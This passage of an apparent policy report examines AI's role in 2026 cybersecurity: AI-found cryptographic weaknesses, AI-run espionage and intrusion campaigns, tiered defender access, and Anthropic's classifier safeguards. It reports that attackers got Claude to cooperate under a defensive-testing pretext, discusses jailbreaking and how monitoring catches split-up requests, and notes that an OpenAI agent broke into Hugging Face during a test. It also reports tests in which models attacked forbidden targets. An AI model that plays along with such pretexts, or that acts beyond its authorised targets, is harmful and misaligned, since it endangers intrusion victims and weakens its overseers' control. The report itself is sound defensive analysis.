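The flaws described so far are all programming mistakes, which a programmer can correct. A weakness in an encryption algorithm is harder to deal with, because a program can implement the algorithm perfectly and still be insecure. Developers have to replace the algorithm in every program that uses it, and two computers can switch only when both support the new one. Switching also doesn't protect old messages. A spy who recorded an encrypted file in 2026 and can break the encryption in 2032 can read the file, even if its owner switched algorithms in between.

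Most secure connections on the internet start with RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Both rely on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. A powerful enough quantum computer could reverse them, so NIST has published post-quantum standards based on different mathematics. Trump signed an order in June giving federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

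AI has made that timetable look slow. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a common cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch immediately.

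Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

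Neither the agencies nor the companies named the algorithms, so outsiders have had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken one such curve, P-256, but he warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from everyone else.

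An attack can be good enough for cryptographers to call a curve broken and still be far too slow to use. The best publicly known attacks on a 256-bit curve need about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that needed 2<sup>110</sup>, which is about 260,000 times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 41 million years to finish it. These numbers are only an illustration, since the real ones are secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

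### Should the research stop?

The government reportedly went beyond warnings. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Reuters then reported that Google had paused as well (Geo News, 2026, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*). Its two anonymous sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit what commercial users could do.

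The extent of the pause is disputed. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause. On 8 December, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA was contesting the accounts of its request.

The best argument for a pause is that finding flaws early helps less with encryption than with ordinary software. A company that finds a browser flaw can have it fixed within weeks. If it finds a faster attack on elliptic curves, the world may need years to respond, and anyone who stole the method could use it in the meantime. Intelligence officials reportedly fear that China will steal the work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called encryption a special case in which the government is right to decide who sees what and when.

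Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports coordination with the security agencies and careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she objects to slowing the research itself, because people trust an encryption scheme only after experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the field. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that this is the best time to discover which new algorithms are weak, since the world is choosing them now.

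The events of December mostly support Goldwasser. The discoveries led Anthropic and OpenAI to bring their migration forward by years, and Google and Mozilla also sped up theirs, without anyone publishing an attack. A pause would do little good unless it also delayed rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Fear of theft is a good reason to secure the results, which the companies say they have done, but a weaker reason to stop looking for them.

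Secrecy also carries risks. Soghoian worries that organisations will rush a change that needs years of planning and testing, and take down important systems. They also can't know which systems to replace first unless someone tells them which algorithms are weak. He proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them speak, and having NIST rather than the NSA speak for the government, because the NSA's code-breakers may benefit if a weakness stays unfixed.

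Anthropic and OpenAI are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. Those safeguards can't cover an open-weight model with the same mathematical ability. If open-weight developers are no further behind in mathematics than in hacking, such a model could appear in the first half of 2027. That is when the two companies hope to finish protecting themselves, and it is years before the deadlines for most federal systems.

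## Attacks carried out with AI so far

Attackers have used AI agents to steal data from governments, companies and political parties, mostly with models weaker than Mythos Preview. Some of these agents worked for hours or days with little human direction. No publicly known attack of this kind has yet caused a disaster, such as a long blackout or the collapse of a payment system.

### From the first campaign to the summer of 2026

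Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed the first large case, five months before the company announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which got Claude to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive testing for a security firm. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) notes that the attackers succeeded in only a small number of cases.

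The 80 to 90% figure describes how the attackers divided the work. It doesn't measure how many of those break-ins a skilled team would have managed without AI, which matters more when deciding whether to release a model.

Sandra Joyce, the head of Google's threat intelligence group, told the US Congress on 4 June 2026 that attackers didn't need the best models and were getting results from less sophisticated ones by building purpose-made scaffolds around them (*Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, 2026). Google had confirmed only one case of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google and the software's maker released a patch first. Joyce expected that other AI-developed zero-days were already in use. She also described a suspected Chinese group that used agents against Asian technology firms, and a North Korean group that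 sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse exploits.

Her testimony supports the view that attackers still have capable tools when the best model is withheld. But attackers who have built a scaffold for a weak model can often switch it to a stronger one with little change, and so benefit quickly. Their success so far therefore doesn't show that releasing a stronger model would make little difference.

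The attack on Asian government bodies began a month later, in early July. Over four days, eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, searched for flaws and switched tactics when they got stuck (Paganini, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*). The attackers had built their system entirely from publicly available agents. The Israeli security company Dream, which published the case in August, found that the agents had compromised 85 government accounts and taken more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents then moved into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies (Lagonsin, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*).

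Accounts differ on how much the agents did alone. Paganini calls the operation fully autonomous, while OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* calls it "near-autonomous". Dream did not name the attackers or a government behind them, and pointed only to evidence that the attackers used simplified Chinese. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

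The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they aren't typical. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Mythos and Fable.

| Attackers | Work the AI did with little supervision | What they took |
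|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | Rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | Mail from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters | Nearly all of one 34-hour theft | Login tokens from more than 40 companies; over a terabyte of data in another attack |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for flaws around the clock | Student data and citizens' records; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
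| One French-speaking hacktivist | Scouted targets and reviewed code | About 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |

People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic's investigators believe that campaigns like these would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. They did not base this on a measured comparison, but the attackers were two undergraduates and a lone activist, and such people do not usually carry out attacks on this scale.

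Another attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal, targeted about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. Restricting access has a drawback, as this case shows, because it makes the model worth stealing, and each outside company with access is another place thieves can try to steal it from.

### The joint warning of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, intelligence and security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier models would fundamentally change both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026).

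Two months before that, Google had not yet seen widespread mass attacks by fully autonomous agents (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*), but by the autumn it had. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal group whose agents completed a mass exploitation campaign in six hours. On 16 November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish with no person involved. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that watches for new patches, infers what each one fixes, writes an exploit and uses it. The system combines frontier models with others that the attackers run themselves. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

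Otto notes that an OpenAI agent also broke into the AI development platform Hugging Face in July. The incident is evidence of what a model can do to real systems, but not of misuse by customers.

Reports from governments and large companies then arrived in quick succession:

- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in late November. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, but none caused major disruption. The attackers are unknown (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026).
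- Italy's incident response team saw agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours.
- India's team warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments at financial firms, as covered in The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).
- Microsoft linked an attack tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider. The intruder accessed subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

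Britain's NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The June warning was therefore about right on timing but less accurate about the means. The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses was new, and that attackers were combining free attack tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The weaknesses included passwords left in public code, missing logins and badly configured systems, according to The Hacker News.

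The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier. A cheap model in November would then be roughly as capable as the best closed models were in the spring. The threat that the agencies feared from frontier models may be arriving a few months later, through cheaper models.

In November the NCSC also predicted AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). The Swiss cases suggest this is a cautious estimate, at least for attacks that breach systems without disrupting them.

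### What 1.4% means

Individual cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common overall. One way to check is to count the flaws that attackers exploit. VulnCheck lists flaws for which it has evidence of exploitation. By mid-November, the list had 1,363 entries for 2026, or about 1.4% of the year's CVEs. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck regards this share as stable, but adds that the number of exploited flaws is growing.

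The share has actually fallen since 2025, when VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list, according to Bettini (2026). The first-half figures for 2026 come from Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, and subtracting them from the November total gives the last row:

| Period | New CVEs | Newly exploited flaws | Share | Exploited flaws per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,150 | 884 | 1.8% | 74 |
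| January to June 2026 | About 35,000 | 495 | 1.4% | 83 |
| July to 13 November 2026 | About 65,000 | 868 | 1.3% | About 190 |

With seven weeks of the year left, the number of exploited flaws was 54% higher than in all of 2025. If the pace since July continues, the total will reach about 1,670 by the end of December, almost twice the 2025 figure.

Garrity concluded at mid-year that the evidence did not support the hype about AI. Attackers had exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, and had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. He also warned that exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure. The monthly count has more than doubled since then, so his first-half figures are out of date.

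Much of the increase may be very recent. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that combines VulnCheck's list with several others, showed 674 exploited flaws for the first eight months of 2026. If both counts are right, about half of the year's total appeared after August, which fits the NCSC's account. The tracker's makers refuse to calculate exploited flaws as a share of published ones. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the published total grows and the share shrinks even if attackers' behaviour does not change.

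But VulnCheck's count also depends on how actively the company looks for attacks. On 8 November it published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software for medical records, and put deliberately vulnerable copies online as decoys. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. VulnCheck listed all eight OpenEMR flaws that attackers tried, though none was on CISA's list. An entry therefore shows that someone used the flaw at least once, possibly against a decoy, but not how many victims there were or what they lost.

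Google's count is much smaller but also rose. It recorded 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), an increase of about two thirds in the monthly rate. In September, Google attributed the increase to attackers turning patched flaws into exploits faster, rather than to a surge in zero-days. It later counted 22 exploited zero-days in August alone, twice the monthly figure from earlier in the year, though a single month is not enough to establish a trend.

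The speed of attacks is harder to determine. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The two firms probably track very different sets of flaws.

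None of these counts shows whether the attackers used AI. Exploitation was also rising before the 2026 models existed. Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of exploited high-severity and critical flaws more than doubled in 2025. AI probably explains part of the later increase, since Google has observed attackers using it to exploit flaws, but nobody has measured how much.

### Why it is hard to say who did it

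Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic no longer considers that reliable, because a lone activist with a good model can now run a similar campaign. Investigators also group attacks by the malware they share. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, expects such grouping to become much harder as spies use AI to expand their collections of malware. The remaining evidence is often weak. For example, Google attributed the November attack to Russian speakers based on comments in the code, which anyone could have written in Russian.

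Identifying the model is difficult too. A developer can search the logs of its own service, but it has no logs from an open-weight model running on the attacker's machine. Some attackers use several models at once. Cybersecurity News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) describes a campaign that used both Anthropic's coding tool and a Chinese open-weight model, so neither developer could have seen all of it. Others steal customers' access keys, so their activity appears under the customers' names.

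The known cases are a skewed sample. Claude appears in many of them partly because Anthropic looks for misuse and publishes what it finds. Careless attackers are also easier to catch. A DeepSeek-based agent that scanned more than 460 targets and breached at least three was discovered only because it accidentally exposed its own files (CybersecAsia, *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error*, 2026). Other attacks have almost certainly gone unnoticed. Some reports may also overcount AI attacks, since security companies that sell protection against them benefit from finding them.

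### What the lack of a catastrophe shows

GPT-5.5 has been on general release for about seven months without a known catastrophe, which is good evidence against the most extreme predictions. If such a release led to one catastrophic attack a month on average, the chance of seven months without one would be *e*<sup>−7</sup>, or about 0.1%. But seven months is too short to rule out an average of one every two years, which would still be appalling, because the chance of seven months without an attack would then be *e*<sup>−7/24</sup>, or about 75%.

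Harm can also come long after a model is released, because attackers first have to get past its safeguards, build a scaffold and learn which targets the scaffold works on. Anthropic documented largely autonomous espionage by a state-sponsored group in November 2025, and by September 2026 it had found the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated. Spies also try to stay hidden, so an attack that began in May 2026 may not become public until 2027 or later.

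Safeguards such as GPT-5.5's filters are another possible reason for the limited attack activity so far. Anthropic credits its own safeguards for the lack of malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, but those models also had fewer users for much of the period, and the company can only count misuse that it detects. If safeguards do explain the limited activity, it is weak evidence of what would happen if a model's weights were published.

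Attackers may also have had little reason to try hard to break the filters on expensive models, because cheap ones can still get into systems that have no login or whose passwords have leaked. That could change as defenders fix these weaknesses. The experience with GPT-5.5 also can't be extended to later models. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's most difficult network in every run, had been on sale for less than a month by early December.

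## Access limited to vetted defenders: Project Glasswing and OpenAI's tiers

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to give defenders a head start, but they disagreed about how many people should get one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and withheld it from the public. OpenAI sold a filtered model to everyone and let defenders apply for a version that refuses fewer requests. By the autumn, both companies were using tiered access.

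### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic looked for partners whose software many others rely on. For most of the partners it added in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* put the first group at around 40 organisations, which may not include the twelve launch partners. At least two organisations in the first group belonged to the US federal government, and the NSA was testing the model even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

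On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, based in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among the new partners, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

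Partners who joined in June got a shorter head start than the first partners. If open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, a model like Mythos Preview would become available to anyone between August and November. That would give the first partners four to seven months to prepare and the June partners about two to five. The later group was more likely to include the organisations that needed the most time, such as utilities and hospitals, which are often slow to patch.

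Anthropic has committed up to $100 million in free usage, or about $500,000 for each of 200 partners if they shared it equally. That would pay for 25 searches on the scale of the thousand runs on OpenBSD. The credits matter less to a large company than permission to use the model, but a non-profit that maintains free software might not be able to search at all without them.

In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers, as Riley (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. The programme had started in May to let security professionals use Anthropic's public models without some of the cyber safeguards. Google also gave vetted defenders the first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model in September.

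### What OpenAI's tiers unlock

OpenAI calls its tiered programme Trusted Access for Cyber. The company has released four cyber models this year:

| Month | Most permissive model | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fewer refusals, and analysis of compiled programs without their source code |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | A separate top tier for penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks on a client's systems |
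| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Far fewer refusals on advanced attack tasks |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Stronger exploit writing, and training to stay within authorised targets |

AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity* describes GPT-5.4-Cyber, which came out a week after Mythos Preview. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils "Daybreak"* lists OpenAI's three access levels from May: GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

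Many defenders still complained that models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI responded in August with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives access to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the external filters that screen cyber requests. It is meant for tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking patches. Red also gives access to the specialised cyber models.

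Removing the filters makes little difference to the most sensitive requests, because the model's own training also makes it refuse. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test using requests for chains of exploits, ways round a login and similar help. Ordinary Sol completed 1.5% of them, Sol through Daybreak Blue 2.0%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. One request was for a tool that either a penetration tester or a thief might need, a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with that request.

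GPT-5.6-Cyber complies with requests much more readily than Sol, but it is not consistently more skilled. It did better at turning known flaws into exploits on OpenAI's version of ExploitGym. Sol did better on ExploitBench's standard 300-turn test and on a test of finding and reporting flaws, where GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote reports that were too short.

This creates a risk that Glasswing did not have in April, when Mythos Preview had no public version to jailbreak. An attacker who wants Daybreak Red's capabilities can try to get an approved account, or can jailbreak the public model, which is nearly as capable. OpenAI's vetting can therefore protect the public only as far as the safeguards on its public models work.

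### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and planned to extend it to the whole tier within weeks. The company rates the model's hacking ability as Critical, the top level of its risk framework. In August, OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which GPT-6 Cyber is based, because of the same rating. The Next Web observed at the time that the framework covers what a model can do but not who may use it. That gap matters more now that some customers have access to a Critical model trained for attack work.

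In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same tools. GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). OpenAI has used its own implementation of that benchmark since the summer, so these scores cannot be compared with the academic results for Mythos Preview.

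Much of the gain over GPT-5.6 probably comes from the newer general model rather than the special training. Irregular, whose findings appear in the model's system card, judged GPT-6 Cyber and Astra broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges, although Astra got through AISI's Zero Energy network in every run it finished.

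The special training was also meant to keep the model from attacking systems outside its authorised target. In July, OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face while working on a test, and a customer's agent could similarly stray from its authorised target to someone else's server. OpenAI built a test that gives the model a difficult target surrounded by easy ones it must leave alone. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. Riley reports an observed rate of zero when the instructions were included.

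The fall from 5.51% is large enough to be convincing, but the zero is less informative. A rate of 0.07% implies at least about 1,300 runs. If OpenAI did about as many with the instructions, a true violation rate of around 0.2% could still have produced no violations. The test also measures whether the model obeys the user's limits, and that obedience offers no protection from a user who deliberately names someone else's server as the target.

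### What a stolen account could do

To join Daybreak, applicants verify their identity, secure their accounts, sign legal statements about their work, and accept monitoring and limits on use. Daybreak Red requires separate approval, according to OpenAI's technical documentation page *Daybreak Red*. Government agencies go through the same vetting as companies.

But these checks don't reveal intent. Suppose an approved tester asks the model to break into a hospital's patient database. The request reads the same whether the hospital hired her or she plans to sell the records.

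Someone who stole a Daybreak Red account would get a model that hardly ever refuses. Since 1 September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, small devices that must be present at login. The keys stop a thief who has only a password, but may not stop one who has taken over the member's computer or copied the cookies that keep the browser logged in, as the Mac program in OpenAI's example would. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from an approved network, so a thief would usually have to work from inside the customer's systems.

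Wider access increases this risk even if the checks work equally well for every applicant. If one account in a thousand is stolen or misused each year, a programme with 200 accounts has an 18% chance of at least one such case in a year, while a programme with 10,000 accounts would have ten on average. But Glasswing's 200 members are organisations, and each may let many employees use the model, so the difference in risk between the programmes could be smaller than it looks from the membership figures.

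Monitoring has to detect misuse when an account falls into the wrong hands. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with the company more often when a user asks for high-risk work, and that it had added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). If OpenAI detects abuse, it can require a new login, reduce the account's quota, move the account to a lower tier or remove it.

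Monitoring is also a problem for honest defenders, because their sessions may contain details of unpatched flaws. In late October OpenAI told members that it would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Researchers objected that they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

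Anthropic is trying another approach for business customers whose conversations it does not keep. An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless, such as asking what a server runs, then how a certain crash works, then how to hide a file. Detecting the pattern requires looking at the requests together. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a tool Anthropic put into public beta in November does this while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud.

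### Who is left out

Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's 200 partners made up 0.1% of that group.

Organizations without access still benefit when a partner fixes the browser or operating system they use. Those fixes do much less for a hospital with a leaked password or a badly configured server, the kinds of weaknesses that recent AI-assisted attackers have used. A software maker can't fix those, so the hospital needs a tool it can run on its own network or a security firm that will run one for it.

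Small open-source projects are in a similar position. Even Stenberg, whose program curl runs almost everywhere, got a report instead of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic has since promised to prioritise maintainers of critical open-source software, and it works with Alpha-Omega, which helps maintainers handle bug reports. OpenAI accepts applications from individuals, which should suit a lone maintainer better than a programme built around large institutions.

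The same large firms still tend to get access first. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6-Cyber to partners such as Accenture, Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and IBM, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cisco and Cloudflare were already in Glasswing. Starting with these companies is defensible because some of them sell security services to thousands of smaller customers, but those customers have to pay to benefit.

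Access for other countries has followed American alliances. A week after releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI showed it to about 50 federal cyber defenders in Washington. It also began briefing Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to get them vetted and signed up. In its April plan, OpenAI promised to extend access over time to "trusted democratic allies". Anthropic consulted the US government before admitting its foreign partners, and says it intends to expand access to many more countries.

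Countries that get access may lose it. The US government later used an export control directive to suspend all access to two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A foreign electricity company that builds its defences around an American model could lose access in the same way. That gives even close allies a reason to want open-weight models, although attackers can download those too.

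### What each programme has achieved

The evidence for Glasswing is better than for OpenAI's tiers, because much of it comes from the partners' own work. Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the company's usual number of patches. At a partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Anthropic selected these examples, and the partners were also searching harder than before, so the figures don't isolate what the model contributed. But they show that organisations with access used the model and fixed flaws.

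Most of the results OpenAI has publicised come from its own researchers, who used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find over 400 flaws in the core of one operating system and GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. Johnson reports that all the Firefox flaws have patches, while Riley reports that many do. OpenAI could have done this useful work without giving any outsider access, so it is little evidence of whether the tiers help the schools and water utilities for which OpenAI designed them. The customer OpenAI quotes in its August announcement, SpecterOps, is the specialist firm that helped AISI build Zero Energy. Its technology chief said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved in weeks.

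The experience of Anthropic's customers is better evidence for OpenAI's position. The businesses that quickly patched their own code with Claude Security were using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Organisations that have never searched their code for vulnerabilities may benefit more from an ordinary model and someone to install the fixes than from a place in either programme.

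## Claude Fable 5: released in June 2026, withdrawn by order, and restored

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it hoped to sell similar models once it had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June, having decided that its safeguards were ready, it released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone with the new safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to Project Glasswing partners, without the cyber safeguards. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to shut down both forms worldwide. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

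### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so only the safeguards make Fable 5 safer to sell. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 wrote a full working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%) in the Firefox test that Anthropic had also used on Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8, until then Anthropic's most capable public model, did so in 8.8% of attempts.

AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 and found the model about as capable as Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but failed Cooling Tower. No model completed a new range called Doing Life, which adds antivirus software and signed network traffic, but Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model did.

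Fable 5 relies heavily on classifiers, which work in two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal calculations, screens all traffic. It sends anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange. If the exchange is blocked, on most services Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. A customer who can't get past the classifiers therefore has roughly the hacking ability of Opus 4.8. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, even from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

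On ExploitBench, the test built from known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. On average, they flagged a run after 27 of a possible 300 turns. The requests for an exploit were open, so the result doesn't show how the classifiers handle disguised ones.

### Whom the classifiers block

Anthropic later published the four classes into which the classifiers sort cyber requests:

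| Class | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
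| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches, investigating a break-in | Allow |

Searches for vulnerabilities are especially hard to classify. Which of the two dual-use classes a search belongs to depends on how difficult the flaw is to find, and often nobody knows how difficult it is until the search is over.

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty through what it calls a safety margin, setting the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the damage from a minor jailbreak, which may unlock only behaviour that Anthropic considers low-risk.

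The safeguards also interrupt honest users. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that they trigger in under 5% of sessions. But that average could hide a much higher rate for security workers, who make up a small part of the customer base. If 3% of all sessions concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average could still be under 5%.

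Early experience suggests that the classifiers seriously disrupted security workers' jobs. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response and forensics work to Opus 4.8, according to a news report reposted on longform.social. Anthropic lists incident response as benign. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that even asking about jailbreaks during a search for recent literature triggered the classifiers.

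Even if such a system works well, most of the people it interrupts will be innocent. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers interrupt 4% of all sessions. Then at least 399 of every 400 interrupted sessions are legitimate. Those users get an answer from Opus 4.8, which is better than a refusal, but it isn't the model they paid for.

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

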